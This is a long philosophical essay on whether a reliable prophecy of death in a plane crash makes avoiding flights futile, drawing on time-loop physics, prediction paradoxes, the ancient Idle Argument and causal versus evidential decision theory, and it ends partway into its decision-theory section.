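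Lewis considered a guardian of this sort, a chaperone who protects the past from time travellers, and dismissed it as "a boring evasion". Tim's story and the story of the sea crossing are both consistent without a guardian, because people often miss their targets for ordinary reasons and half of all crossings are calm.

A commenter raised another objection to the last-step rule, doubting that the world divides into separate branching points where something could intervene. To see why this matters, suppose instead that 99 per cent of ships caught in storms sink, and nobody survives a sinking. The overall chances are the same as before. But if the storm and the sinking both keep their usual chances, you can find yourself on a sinking ship with no ending left that the prophecy permits. Something must then have prevented the sinking, or perhaps the storm, and the rule gives no reason to choose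 one over the other. The whole-history rule gives 1 in 101 however you divide up the voyage.

The choice of rule also affects the plane case. Under the last-step rule, you decide whether to fly with the same odds as before, and a plane crash then kills you wherever you are. If the starting odds were even, your chance of flying is still 50 per cent, not 99, so the prophecy is no evidence about your choice. This is close to what aspera's relative believed. On the invented figures, it would mean that half of the people with true prophecies are killed by falling aircraft, although without intervention such deaths are a hundred times rarer than deaths on board.

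### Physicists' models of time loops

General relativity permits *closed timelike curves*, which are paths through space and time that lead back into their own past. Nobody has observed one, but physicists have worked out how matter might behave on such a path, and two of their models give quite different answers about the sea crossing.

*Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) presents one model. In an ordinary experiment, *postselection* means keeping only the runs that end in a chosen way. In this model, the selection is a law of nature. Quantum mechanics gives each possible history an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives a probability. If the traveller who enters the loop doesn't match the traveller who came out of it, that history has an amplitude of zero and never happens. The model then scales up the probabilities of the remaining histories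 so that they total 1.

This is the quantum version of dividing by 50.5 per cent in the sea crossing. It also makes unlikely failures certain when they are the only way to avoid a contradiction. Suppose a time traveller tries to kill her grandfather with a gun that misfires once in a million shots, and nothing else can save him. The histories in which the gun works are contradictory, so it is certain to misfire.

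The selection can affect events from before the loop existed. *Perfect state distinguishability and computational speedups with postselected closed timelike curves* (2010) describes a circuit in which a later loop forces the result of an earlier measurement. The storm in the sea crossing is like that measurement. It comes before the death that can't happen, and it becomes less likely because it usually leads to that death. Postselected curves therefore support the whole-history rule.

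Lloyd and colleagues also ran a simulation with single photons. They used a photon's polarisation to represent the traveller going forward in time and its path to represent the traveller going back. A rotating plate served as a "quantum gun" that could flip the polarisation, which counted as the photon killing its former self. Two probes recorded the polarisation before and after the shot. The team kept only the runs in which the photon left the apparatus in the right state. In those runs, the probes disagreed with probability 0.01 ± 0.04, so there was no sign that any photon had killed its former self. Fewer runs passed the selection as the gun became more accurate. Because the experimenters did the selecting themselves, the experiment shows how the model works but can't establish whether a real time loop would select histories in the same way.

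The other model, which David Deutsch published in 1991, requires much less. Whatever enters the loop must be in the same state as whatever comes out, but that state can be a mixture of possibilities. In the grandfather paradox, let *p* be the chance that a living traveller comes out of the time machine. If she comes out, she prevents her own birth, and if she doesn't, she is born and sets off. So *p* must equal 1 − *p*, which makes it one half. This is a fixed point, like the grey film. As *Quantum Interactions with Closed Timelike Curves and Superluminal Signaling* (2013) explains, a suitable state always exists, and if there are several, Deutsch chooses the one with the greatest entropy, roughly the most mixed one.

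In Deutsch's model the traveller does kill her grandfather. A living traveller entering the loop corresponds to a dead one coming out, and vice versa, so only the overall proportions of living and dead travellers match. *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) points out that the traveller who emerges has no correlation with anything outside the loop at that time. This matters a great deal for prophecy, because it means her memories of the future are no longer valid.

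Suppose you receive a message about the sea crossing through a loop of Deutsch's kind, and you will sail whatever it says. You have a 49.5 per cent chance of dying, so the message must be "you will die at sea" 49.5 per cent of the time and "you will not" the rest. But the message has no correlation with the weather and is uninformative, even though it came from the future. If you hear that you will not die, you still face a 50 per cent chance of a storm and a 49.5 per cent chance of death.

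In Deutsch's model, the storm keeps its usual chance, as it does under the last-step rule. The ending differs from that rule's because nothing in the model keeps you alive. The model doesn't fully support either rule. In the plane case, someone who intends to fly whatever the message says would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash after hearing the prophecy.

Physicists haven't settled which model is right. Lloyd and colleagues compare the two and prefer their own, partly because it doesn't need a separate rule about entropy. They accept that both rest on reasonable assumptions, and that deciding between them may require a full quantum theory of gravity or the discovery of a real time loop.

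Wallman and Bartlett (2010), in *Revisiting consistency conditions for quantum states of systems on closed timelike curves*, raise a different worry about Deutsch's solution. If a mixed state only describes what an observer knows, Deutsch's condition can hide a paradox without resolving it. An observer can consistently believe that the traveller has a 50 per cent chance of being alive, but the traveller is in fact either alive or dead, and both possibilities still lead to a contradiction. *Would the Existence of CTCs Allow for Nonlocal Signaling?* (2016) argues that Deutsch's condition must depend on something like Novikov's principle in any case.

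The plane-crash puzzle assumes you have good reason to believe the prophet. News from one of Deutsch's loops wouldn't give you such a reason, however honest the traveller was. If the prophecy is reliable, and you have no evidence of a guardian who intervenes at the last moment, you should weigh the whole histories that fit the prophecy.

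## Checking whether the prophecy can be told to someone who will act on it

A prophet who wants to tell you the truth has to allow for your reaction, because the prophecy must still be true after you act on it. With some listeners this is impossible, however much the prophet knows.

### Announcements as fixed points

You can treat a person's response to a prophecy as a function whose input is the prophet's announcement and whose output is what then happens to the person. An announcement is true if the output matches the input, so a true announcement is a fixed point of the function. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express this as an equation. In slightly different notation, it is *P* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the prediction and *R*(*P*) is the outcome once the person has heard it. If the prophet instead seals the prediction in an envelope, the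 outcome doesn't depend on *P*, so the prophet no longer has to find a prediction that stays true after the person hears it.

Suppose you have a ticket for one flight on a particular day. The flight would crash with probability *f* (1 in 100,000), and an aircraft would hit your house with probability *g* (1 in 10 million). Suppose also that these events are independent of each other and don't depend on the prophet, who must announce either "you will die in a plane crash" or "you will not". An *ignorer* flies whatever the prophet announces. An *avoider* stays at home if the prophet announces death in a crash, and otherwise flies.

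| The day | Chance | True announcements to an ignorer | True announcements to an avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight safe, house safe | almost 1 | "you will not" | "you will not" |
| Flight would crash, house safe | about 1 in 100,000 | "you will" | none |
| Flight safe, aircraft would hit house | about 1 in 10 million | "you will not" | either |
| Flight would crash, aircraft would hit house | 1 in a trillion | "you will" | "you will" |

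If the flight would crash and staying home is safe, an avoider who hears "you will die in a plane crash" stays home and lives, while one who hears "you will not" boards and dies, so both predictions turn out false. Saying nothing doesn't help if the avoider knows that the prophet always warns people and takes silence as an all-clear, because the avoider then boards and dies without a warning.

The prophet can therefore truthfully say "you will die in a plane crash" on about 1 day in 100,000 to someone who will ignore it, but on only 1 day in 10 million to someone who will respond by never flying. The prophet can never truthfully tell the second person "you will die as a passenger in a plane crash".

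Real avoiders are less reliable than this. If 1 in 100 of them boards despite the warning, the prophecy can be true on about 1 day in 5 million, and in half of those cases the avoider dies on board. An undated prophecy also makes lapses more likely, because it is much harder to stay off planes for fifty years than for a day.

A *contrarian* tries to do the opposite of whatever anyone foretells. With prophecies about crash deaths, a contrarian behaves like an avoider. On hearing "you will die", they stay at home. On hearing "you will not", they may fly, but nearly every flight lands safely, so the prophet is still right unless the contrarian deliberately crashes the plane. The two differ when the prophet foretells something the contrarian controls, such as whether they will fly today. The contrarian does the opposite of either announcement, so neither is ever true, and the equation becomes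 *P* = not-*P*. Rummens and Cuypers contrast this with a fatalist who does whatever anyone predicts. The equation is then *P* = *P*, and the prophet would be right even if they chose the announcement at random.

The kind of prophet determines what happens to an avoider whose flight would crash. If the prophet is a time traveller who never errs and never fails to warn, no self-consistent history contains both a flight that would crash and a passenger who avoids it, so either the flight is safe or the avoider slips up. If the prophet is a mechanic who has seen the state of the engine, the warning turns out to be false. Among 10 million avoiders, such a mechanic would be wrong about 100 times and would save about 100 lives. You therefore can't judge a prophet whose listeners heed the warnings by how often the foretold disaster happens.

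### Cassandra and Jonah

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares two prophets, Cassandra and Jonah. Apollo gave Cassandra foresight and then doomed her to be disbelieved, so her listeners ignored her prophecies, which came true. People believed Jonah and acted to prevent what he had foretold, so it did not happen.

Cassandra could also foretell that her listeners would ignore her, which creates a puzzle. In Gaifman's modern version, Eve is thinking of lending $1,000 to Clive, who promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra warns her that Clive probably won't pay, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve combines Cassandra's probabilities with her own, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8 because Cassandra has a good record. With these combined probabilities, the loan is a bad idea. But if Eve refuses, one of Cassandra's predictions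 has failed, so Eve lowers the weight to 0.7, which makes the loan look worthwhile. If Eve then lends, Cassandra's record improves and the loan looks bad again, so Eve will regret either choice.

Gaifman's solution is that a forecast of your own choice can't serve as a reason when you make that choice. Eve should use the warning about Clive, disregard the forecast about herself, and refuse the loan. The prophecy about the plane is harder to split this way, because "you will die in a plane crash" is partly a forecast of what you will do. With even starting odds, a certainly true report made it 99 per cent likely that you would fly. On Gaifman's view, you shouldn't use that 99 per cent while deciding whether to fly, but this restriction on what counts as evidence is controversial.

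### Announcing a probability instead

A prophet who can't truthfully say yes or no might be able to announce a number. Two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, addressed this problem for market forecasts and election polls. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises their result. If the outcome depends continuously on the published figure, and the quantities involved stay within fixed limits, at least one figure will be correct after everyone has reacted to it.

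Suppose your flight is certain to crash. The prophet announces that your chance of dying is *p*, and you board with probability 1 − *p*, so a higher announced chance makes you less likely to board. Your real chance of dying is then 1 − *p*. The announcement is correct if *p* = 1 − *p*, so the prophet can truthfully announce a 50 per cent chance of dying.

The continuity of your response is essential here. In the trip example, flying was worthwhile if it added less than 1 in 1,000 to your risk of death. Suppose you treat the prophet's figure as the risk of flying and board only if it is below that limit. If you board, you are certain to die, and if you stay at home, you are safe (ignoring the small risk there). No figure the prophet gives you is correct, because your response changes abruptly at the limit. It can therefore be harder to make a correct public forecast about someone who applies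 a sharp rule than about someone who wavers.

Palacio-Vera points out that even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster has to know exactly how people will respond to it, including how much they will believe it.

### Ismael's counterpredictive device

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains why even a very powerful predictor can't correctly tell a contrarian what they will do. She assumes a deterministic universe, in which the laws of physics and the complete state of things at one time fix everything that happens later. She supposes that it contains a *natural oracle*, a person or machine that can work out the whole future from its knowledge of the past. It also contains a *counterpredictive device*, a box that flashes red if you feed it the prediction "green" and green if you feed it "red". Such a box would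 be easy to build. She also requires the oracle to reveal its prediction to the box before the box acts.

An oracle could easily predict which light will come on if it kept its prediction secret. Once it has to reveal the prediction, the prediction becomes one of the causes of the flash. To work out which light will come on, the oracle must first work out what it will predict, and the box will do the opposite of whatever it predicts. More facts or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the prediction would still help cause the flash.

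Rummens and Cuypers add that the oracle may know what will happen. Suppose the choices are 0 and 1, and the oracle prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. It can foresee that it will print 0 and that the device will respond with 1. But it can't correct its answer to 1, because the device would then respond with 0. An observer outside the universe could predict correctly, because the prediction wouldn't reach the device.

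Determinism could still be true. The box is a simple deterministic machine, and the state of the universe can fix both the oracle's mistake and the flash that follows. Ismael concludes that determinism doesn't guarantee that an oracle could exist. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if the list is complete, because an unlisted object could always have disturbed the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so tomorrow's events depend partly on things whose influence can't have reached you today. In both theories, nobody inside the universe can gather all the information needed to predict an event with certainty.

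The device doesn't prove that people have free will either, since a box with two lights is as unpredictable to the oracle as a stubborn person. Ismael concludes only that your ability to defy any prediction revealed to you is compatible with determinism. In an earlier chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), she approached the question through human choices, asking whether anything could stop you from carrying out a policy of defying such predictions. She expects most people to say no.

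Other philosophers doubt that the puzzle tells us anything about oracles. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that you can resolve it without denying that oracles are possible. They compare it to saying that you correctly predict someone will have eggs for breakfast and that, because they hear this, they won't have eggs, which is incoherent. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the encounter is logically impossible but wants an explanation of why. He finds Ismael's 2019 explanation inadequate and defends an earlier one of hers, on which the laws of nature are patterns in the whole of history. If the device's future behavior partly determines the laws, an oracle can't know all the laws beforehand. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the puzzle has any implications for determinism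 or the predictability of deterministic systems.

Garrett and Joaquin's simpler diagnosis is enough for the plane-crash prophecy. A time traveller doesn't calculate your death from the laws of physics, so the limits on calculation don't apply. Ismael distinguishes information *about* the future, which someone derives from the past, from information *from* the future, which she likens to a crystal ball. But Garrett and Joaquin point out that the same puzzle arises for a being who receives information from the future, whether or not determinism is true. A traveller who has read the report on your crash can know that you will die. If telling you would prevent the death, the traveller won't succeed in telling you.

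### The bilking objection

Some philosophers have used the same conflict to argue that no cause can come after its effect. This is called the *bilking* objection, after an old word for cheating someone out of what they are owed.

Suppose someone claims that a crash on Friday causes a message to arrive the previous Monday. You wait until Monday and, if the message arrives, you ground the plane. If you succeed, the message came without the crash, so the crash can't have caused it. Grounding a plane isn't difficult, and it can't undo the message's arrival, so it seems that you could refute the claim whenever you liked.

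Ismael quotes a mechanical version from the philosopher John Earman. A rocket can fire a probe into its own past and is programmed to do so unless a safety switch is on. The switch turns on only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If the rocket fires the probe, the probe comes back and the switch stops the rocket from firing it. If the rocket doesn't fire, no probe comes back, the switch stays off and the rocket fires.

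The main reply is that if the crash caused the message, then the crash happened, so anyone who tried to prevent it failed. If somebody grounded the plane, something else must have caused the message that time. It doesn't follow that a crash could never cause an earlier message. Lewis's Tim, who travels back in time to kill his grandfather, fails for the same reason. He might slip on a banana peel, just as Earman's sensor might jam.

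One slip on a banana peel is unremarkable, but a world full of people determined to defy true prophecies would seem to need one such accident after another. Ismael accepts that the starting conditions of that world would have to set up these accidents. She finds this less surprising in a world with time loops, where we should expect strange restrictions, than in an ordinary deterministic one.

Judging by the invented figures, you would probably see a lack of warnings more often than a string of accidents. If a hundred people in different towns, all of whom would reliably avoid flying, received true prophecies for the same day, a hundred aircraft would have to fall on their houses. It is far more likely that hardly any of them would receive one. The bilking objection gives you good reason to doubt anyone who claims to regularly deliver true warnings to people who could easily act on them,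 though it doesn't show that a later crash can't cause an earlier message.

### Warnings that cause what they foretell

A warning can also help cause the disaster. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses that term for cases in which someone's awareness of the future is a crucial factor in making things turn out as foretold. Not all of these are causal loops. In one of her examples, from a children's television series, a fortune-teller tells a man that he will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. This isn't a loop, because his wearing the shoes doesn't explain why the fortune-teller made the prediction.

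A loop requires the prophet to have spoken because of the future event. Rennick imagines that God sees a faithful follower dying on Wednesday and warns him on Monday to put his affairs in order. The man panics, which leads to a fatal heart attack on Wednesday. His death therefore led to the warning that brought it about. The loop would also work if a time traveller gave the warning.

The listener usually has to believe the warning, but doesn't always have to understand it. In another of Rennick's stories, Sue misreads a prophecy and thinks her twin sister Prue will be trapped in the cellar. Sue rushes down to save her, forgets the keys and traps herself, as the prophecy had foretold.

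Suppose a traveller tells you that you will die in a plane crash. You decide you can't trust the airlines, so you charter a small aircraft, choose the pilot and read the maintenance log yourself. The aircraft crashes and kills you. This is a loop like the one at the railway station. If you had heard nothing, you would have taken the airliner and landed safely.

A reader may ask where the idea of chartering an aircraft came from. Lewis accepted that a loop as a whole may have no explanation, and Rennick reports two other replies. Richard Hanley thinks it is a mistake to ask where the information came from "in the first place", because a loop has no beginning. Michael Levin points out that we can't say where atoms ultimately came from either, and that we expect an answer for a loop only because we can see all of it at once.

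Rennick thinks prophecy loops are less troublesome than some other causal loops. If an object goes round a loop, any wear it suffers must somehow be undone before it starts again, but a prophecy doesn't wear out. A prophecy also usually contains much less information than, say, the plans for a time machine that an inventor receives from his older self.

People can also cooperate with a prophecy. Rennick describes seers in Garth Nix's novels who have visions of admitting new members and then admit them because of the visions. This requires no great coincidence, and Rennick expects most prophecy loops to be like this. Few people would cooperate with a prophecy of their own death, though, so the chartered aircraft case requires some bad luck, and how much depends on the precaution. Suppose, again inventing the figure, that a chartered aircraft kills its passengers on 1 trip in 1,000.

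| What you do on hearing "you will die in a plane crash" | Days on which the announcement would be true |
|---|---|
| Charter a small aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ignore it and take the airliner | 1 in 100,000 |
| Stay at home | 1 in 10 million |

Each figure is just the ordinary risk of dying in a crash, given what you do after the warning. A loop doesn't make a chartered aircraft any more likely to crash. The possibility of loops is therefore a reason to avoid dangerous precautions, but not to ignore warnings, since taking the airliner is still a hundred times as dangerous as staying at home. The same holds if the prophet is a fraud, because a false prophecy can lead you to take a small aircraft as easily as a true one.

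On nearly every day when the chartered aircraft would crash, the prophet could also have truthfully told you "you will not die in a plane crash", because after hearing that you would have taken the airliner and landed safely. A prophet who knew how you respond to warnings and could choose either announcement would have a strong reason to choose the reassuring one.

Stories about prophecy tend to make precautions look worse than they are. The notes to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* retell a well-known one from Somerset Maugham, in which a merchant in Baghdad sees Death make what looks like a threatening gesture and flees to Samarra. Death had only been surprised to see him in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra. The story is memorable because running away was fatal. Stories in which someone runs away and survives are duller, so we hear fewer of them.

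## Testing the claim that avoidance is futile

The story about Samarra suggests that running away from death is useless. The futility argument claims to prove this for the plane-crash prophecy:

1. You will die in a plane crash.
2. So if you fly, you will die in a plane crash, and if you stay at home, you will die in a plane crash.
3. So you would die in a plane crash whatever you did.
4. If you would die in a plane crash whatever you did, avoiding planes would do nothing to save you.
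5. So avoiding planes would do nothing to save you.

Suppose the prophet can't be wrong, so that step 1 is true. Step 2 then follows, at least in a weak sense of "if", and step 4 is hard to dispute. But step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because knowing that you will die in a crash doesn't tell you what would have happened if you had chosen differently.

The mistake is easier to see with a death in the past. Suppose a man boarded a plane last year and died when it crashed. It is certain that he died in a plane crash, and nothing can change that now, but it doesn't follow that he would still have died in one if he had missed the flight. The inference is no better if a time traveller shows you the accident report a year before the crash.

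On the invented figures, step 3 is true only on the 1 day in a trillion when your flight would crash and an aircraft would also hit your house. If you are equally likely to fly or stay at home, you die in a crash on about 1 day in 200,000. Step 3 therefore holds for only about 1 in 5 million of the people who hear a true prophecy.

Avoidance would be futile for everyone if something ensured that you would die in a plane crash wherever you went, as aspera's relative believed and as the last-step rule implies. But that is an extra claim about how the world works, and it doesn't follow from the prophecy.

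### The Idle Argument and Chrysippus's reply

Cicero gives a version of the argument in *De Fato* (44 BC), using illness as the example. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) remarks that it has lasted far longer than a more famous modern argument for fatalism.

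Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". You can say instead that "you will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity, and the rest of the argument stays the same. The futility argument about the plane likewise relies only on the truth of the traveller's report.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that everything happens by fate, replied that fate can include an outcome together with the acts that lead to it. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it is wrong to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because that act is fated too. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Calling the doctor may likewise be as much fated as recovering. Rackham's 1942 translation calls such events "condestinate", but a plainer word is "co-fated".

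Chrysippus's reply shows that an outcome can be settled and still depend on what you do. This remains true if you know the outcome. If you knew for certain that Milo would wrestle, you would infer that he would have an opponent, because he can't wrestle without one. Likewise, if you know that you will die as a passenger in a plane crash, you know that you will board a plane. Your death still depends on your boarding it, so step 3 is false.

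However, the reply gives you no reason to stay at home. The prophecy is only that you will die in a crash, and staying at home could be co-fated with being killed there by a falling aircraft. Some scholars also doubt that the reply fully defends the Stoics. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds most of the ancient commentator's attacks on them unconvincing, but argues that one version of the Idle Argument succeeds.

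Another ancient critic, Carneades, thought Chrysippus's answer was careless. He argued that if earlier causes fixed everything, nothing would be in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. He also held that even the god Apollo could foretell only events whose causes made them necessary. It had always been true that Marcellus, who was consul three times, would die at sea, but Apollo could not have known it, because no cause yet existed that would bring it about.

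This limit would make the futility argument much stronger. If Apollo can foretell only what is already necessary, and boarding a plane is in your power, then he can foretell your death in a crash only if it doesn't depend on whether you board. You could then infer from the prophecy that avoidance was useless. But a time traveller isn't subject to this limit, because their knowledge comes from the crash itself and not from its causes. So you can have more reason to take precautions after hearing from a time traveller than from Carneades's Apollo.

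### Dummett's air raid

Dummett (1964) says in *Bringing About the Past* that the Idle Argument was popular in London during the Second World War. As you set off for the shelter during an air raid, a fatalist tells you that either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, your precautions will be useless, and if it isn't, they will be unnecessary. People made the same point by saying that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't.

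The fatalist reasons that if you are not going to be killed, then you will not be killed even if you take no precautions. Dummett accepts this in a weak sense of "if" that logicians often use, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose you take precautions by going to the shelter. Then "if I take no precautions, I will not be killed" is true, but so is "if I take no precautions, I will be killed". The fatalist's sentence can therefore be true even if the shelter is what saves you.

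The reply addresses the claim that precautions are superfluous, which concerns people who are going to survive. A prophecy of death puts you in the other group. Dummett calls the half of the argument about this group indisputable, and he is right that if you are going to die in a crash, any precautions you actually take will fail. But his point about "if" applies here too. Suppose you are going to board the plane and die. "If I stay at home, I will die in a crash" is then true in the weak sense, but only because you won't stay at home. You can't infer from it what would have happened if you had stayed at home.

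A more recent version of the argument gives the fatalist a better case. In Bledin's *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, the siren interrupts your supper, and the fatalist talks about which option is better:

- If you are going to be killed, you are better off staying where you are, since you will at least finish your supper.
- If you are not going to be killed, you are also better off staying where you are.
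- So, whether or not you are going to be killed, you are better off staying where you are.
- So you are better off staying where you are.

Bledin accepts every step of the argument except the last. Which option is better depends on what you know. The first two lines each assume that you know whether you will be killed, and the conclusion drops that assumption. Since you don't know, you have to allow for the chance that the shelter will save you.

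In his numerical example, a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely. A large bomb kills you wherever you are, and a small one kills you only if you stay at the table. Survival has a utility of 100, death has a utility of −100, and going to the shelter lowers utility by 1. The expected utility of going to the shelter is (−101 + 99 + 99)/3, or about 32, and that of staying is (−100 − 100 + 100)/3, or about −33. Going to the shelter is therefore the better choice, even though staying is better by 1 whether you assume that you will die or that you will live.

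A reliable prophecy weakens this reply, because you now know that you will be killed instead of just supposing it, so the fatalist can simply use the first line. We can extend Bledin's example to test whether the shelter has become useless. Suppose there are 600 people, half of whom go to the shelter, and the bombs fall in the proportions he assumed.

| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
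| In the shelter | 100 killed | 100 survive | 100 survive |
| At the table | 100 killed | 100 killed | 100 survive |

Now suppose a prophet had truthfully told each of the 300 victims that they would be killed. The shelter would still have saved 100 of the 200 who died at the table. Bledin's reply no longer refutes the fatalist's conclusion about which option is better, but it is still false that the victims would have died whatever they did. Decision theories disagree about whether that matters to your choice.

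### What foreknowledge does to the air-raid reply

Dummett was mainly interested in whether it could make sense to act for the sake of something in the past, where the same dilemma arises. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, discuss an example from a paper he wrote in 1954. You discover that an envelope never contains a bill if you say "Click!" before opening it. An objector says that the bill is either in there already or not, so saying "Click!" is either fruitless or redundant. Dummett answers that this doesn't show that a bill is equally likely whether or not you say it.

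The 1964 paper has a more elaborate example that is closer to the prophecy. A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is over by the last two. You might try to convince him that the last two days of dancing are pointless by asking him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. But suppose that when he does, the observers often turn out to have lied. He would then stop believing that he could find out what happened on the hunt independently of whether he was going to dance.

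Dummett concludes that three beliefs are incompatible. In the plane case, these would be that staying at home is correlated with not dying in a crash, that you can stay at home if you choose, and that you can know whether you will die in a crash independently of your intentions. We normally give up the third belief for future events that depend on us. Dummett adds that this might be different if we had foreknowledge, which the prophet seems to provide.

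If the prophet is fallible, you can still give up the last belief. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million, for instance, the prophecy is almost certainly true if you fly but only about as likely to be true as false if you stay at home. Deciding to stay at home should therefore make you doubt the prophecy, much as the chief's dancing made him doubt the observers. If the prophet can't be wrong, that decision gives you no reason for doubt.

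Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees with Dummett that bringing about the past is no more problematic than bringing about the future. But he thinks it makes sense without any restriction on what the agent knows. If he is right, you can try to stay alive even when you know of an infallible prophecy that you will die.

### Gallow's fatalistic illusion

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow explains why step 3 is so tempting. After a reliable prophecy, you have no control over what to believe about your death, because you should expect to die in a crash whether you picture yourself flying or staying at home. Gallow calls it the *fatalistic illusion* to conclude from this that you have no control over the death itself. He distinguishes what you know from what is inevitable. For example, you may know that you are going to oversleep and miss a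 meeting, even though you could still get up.

He suggests getting rid of the illusion by looking at the choice as a better-informed observer would. Suppose a friend has received the prophecy and you can see the state of every aircraft. If the prophecy is true, there are two cases.

Suppose your friend flies, and you can see that the engine is about to fail and that nothing will hit your friend's house. Your friend will die because they boarded the plane and would have survived at home, so you would not say that flying made no difference.

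Now suppose your friend stays at home and an aircraft is about to hit the house. Staying will kill your friend, and flying would almost certainly save them. The choice again makes a difference, but this time you would want your friend to fly. Gallow's test therefore defeats the futility argument without showing that you should avoid flying. To get advice from the test, you need to know how likely each case is, which depends partly on how likely you are to fly.

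The test assumes that you should judge an act by what it would cause, as causal decision theory (CDT) says. A supporter of evidential decision theory (EDT) can object that the observer knows things you don't, and that you have to choose with the information you have.

Gallow also describes a case in which trying really is futile. Someone is about to flip a fair coin and offers you a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if it lands heads. Ordinarily this is a good bet, with an average gain of $25. But a reliable oracle has seen the future and tells you the coin will land tails. You should refuse, because you know you would lose $50.

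The coin and the crash are both foretold, but the coin lands the same way whether or not you bet. An observer who could already see the result would also tell you to refuse the bet. Gallow thinks the coin's objective chance of landing heads is still 50 per cent, while other philosophers think the foreknowledge changes that chance too. You don't have to decide who is right to know what to do, because you know that the coin will land tails and that betting won't affect it.

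A plane-crash prophecy can also be like this. Suppose you are in a hospital bed, too ill to move, and the prophet tells you that an aircraft will hit your ward tonight. Cancelling next week's flight would be as useless as the bet on heads. But in the original puzzle, you can still decide whether to board the plane that might kill you.

### Whether avoidance would postpone the crash

Even if you are certain to die in a plane crash, staying on the ground might delay your death, as one user suggested in the LessWrong thread. This sounds plausible because if only a crash can kill you, making crashes rarer should mean you wait longer for one.

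A simple calculation shows what is wrong with this. Suppose your risk of dying in a plane crash is λ per year and your risk of dying from anything else is μ per year, and that both stay constant. The chance of still being alive after *t* years is *e*^(−(λ+μ)*t*), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the false-alarm rate. The rate at which you die in a crash at time *t* is therefore

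λ × *e*^(−(λ+μ)*t*)

Your overall chance of eventually dying in a crash is λ/(λ + μ). Dividing by this gives the distribution of your time of death, given that a crash is the cause:

(λ + μ) × *e*^(−(λ+μ)*t*)

The average of this distribution is 1/(λ + μ), which is also the average time to death from any cause, so learning that you will die in a crash gives you no information about when you will die.

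We set μ = 1/50 and treat the invented *f* and *g* as yearly risks for someone who flies once a year and someone who never flies. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the prophecy removed every other cause of death, making μ equal to 0 and the average equal to 1/λ.

| Your habits | Yearly crash risk λ | Average time to death, given a crash: 1/(λ + μ) | Average if nothing else can kill you: 1/λ |
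|---|---|---|---|
| Never fly | 1 in 10 million | 50.0 years | 10 million years |
| Fly once a year | 1 in 100,000 | 49.98 years | 100,000 years |
| Fly 100 times a year | 1 in 1,000 | 47.6 years | 1,000 years |

Giving up one flight a year delays the expected crash by about nine days. Giving up a hundred flights a year delays it by a little over two years. That is more than most people would gain, but still far less than the thread's suggestion seems to imply.

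You can die in a plane crash only if nothing else kills you first. People who never fly rarely die in plane crashes, but the few who do are not unusually old. If the crashes that killed them had happened much later, most of them would already have died of something else.

The enormous figures in the last column depend on the assumption that you are immune to illness, old age and car accidents until you die in a plane crash. A true report that you will die in a crash implies that nothing else will kill you, but it doesn't protect you from other causes of death. If something did protect you from them, avoiding planes would be an excellent way to live longer.

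Real risks change with age, so the average wouldn't be exactly 50 years. But crashes are such a small part of the total risk that giving up flying would still barely change your chance of reaching any given age.

The result does change if you delay flying instead of giving it up. Suppose you stay at home for 30 years and then fly once a year. If you are certain to die in a crash, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will happen after you start flying, and your average time to death is about 79 years. Nearly all of the extra 29 years come from learning that other dangers will probably not kill you before one of those later flights does. Delaying your flights doesn't protect you from those other dangers, such as a heart attack.

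All of this applies to a prophecy without a date. If the prophet says that you will die in a plane crash on 3 May, and can't be wrong, no precaution will give you more time. You also needn't avoid flights in April for fear of dying, although you could still get hurt. Your choice on 3 May still matters in the same way, because if you board a plane that day and die, staying at home would almost certainly have kept you alive until at least 4 May.

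Chrysippus might have disagreed, because his example of a simple fact, one that isn't co-fated with anything, was that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. But a date of death can depend on an act, just as a recovery can depend on calling a doctor. If you die on 3 May because you caught the morning flight, the date is co-fated with catching it.

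## Working out what causal and evidential decision theory advise

Most people who die as passengers in a plane crash would have lived if they had stayed at home, even if a prophet foretold their deaths. Causal decision theory (CDT) takes this into account because it compares what your options would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead compares only how likely you are to die given each option and the prophecy.

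### EDT and the false-alarm rate

As before, *p*(fly) and *p*(stay) are your chances of a crash death under each option after the warning. EDT recommends staying at home if the extra risk of flying costs you more than the trip is worth:

1,000 × [*p*(fly) − *p*(stay)] > 1

In other words, the two chances must differ by more than 1 in 1,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chances for each false-alarm rate *e*.

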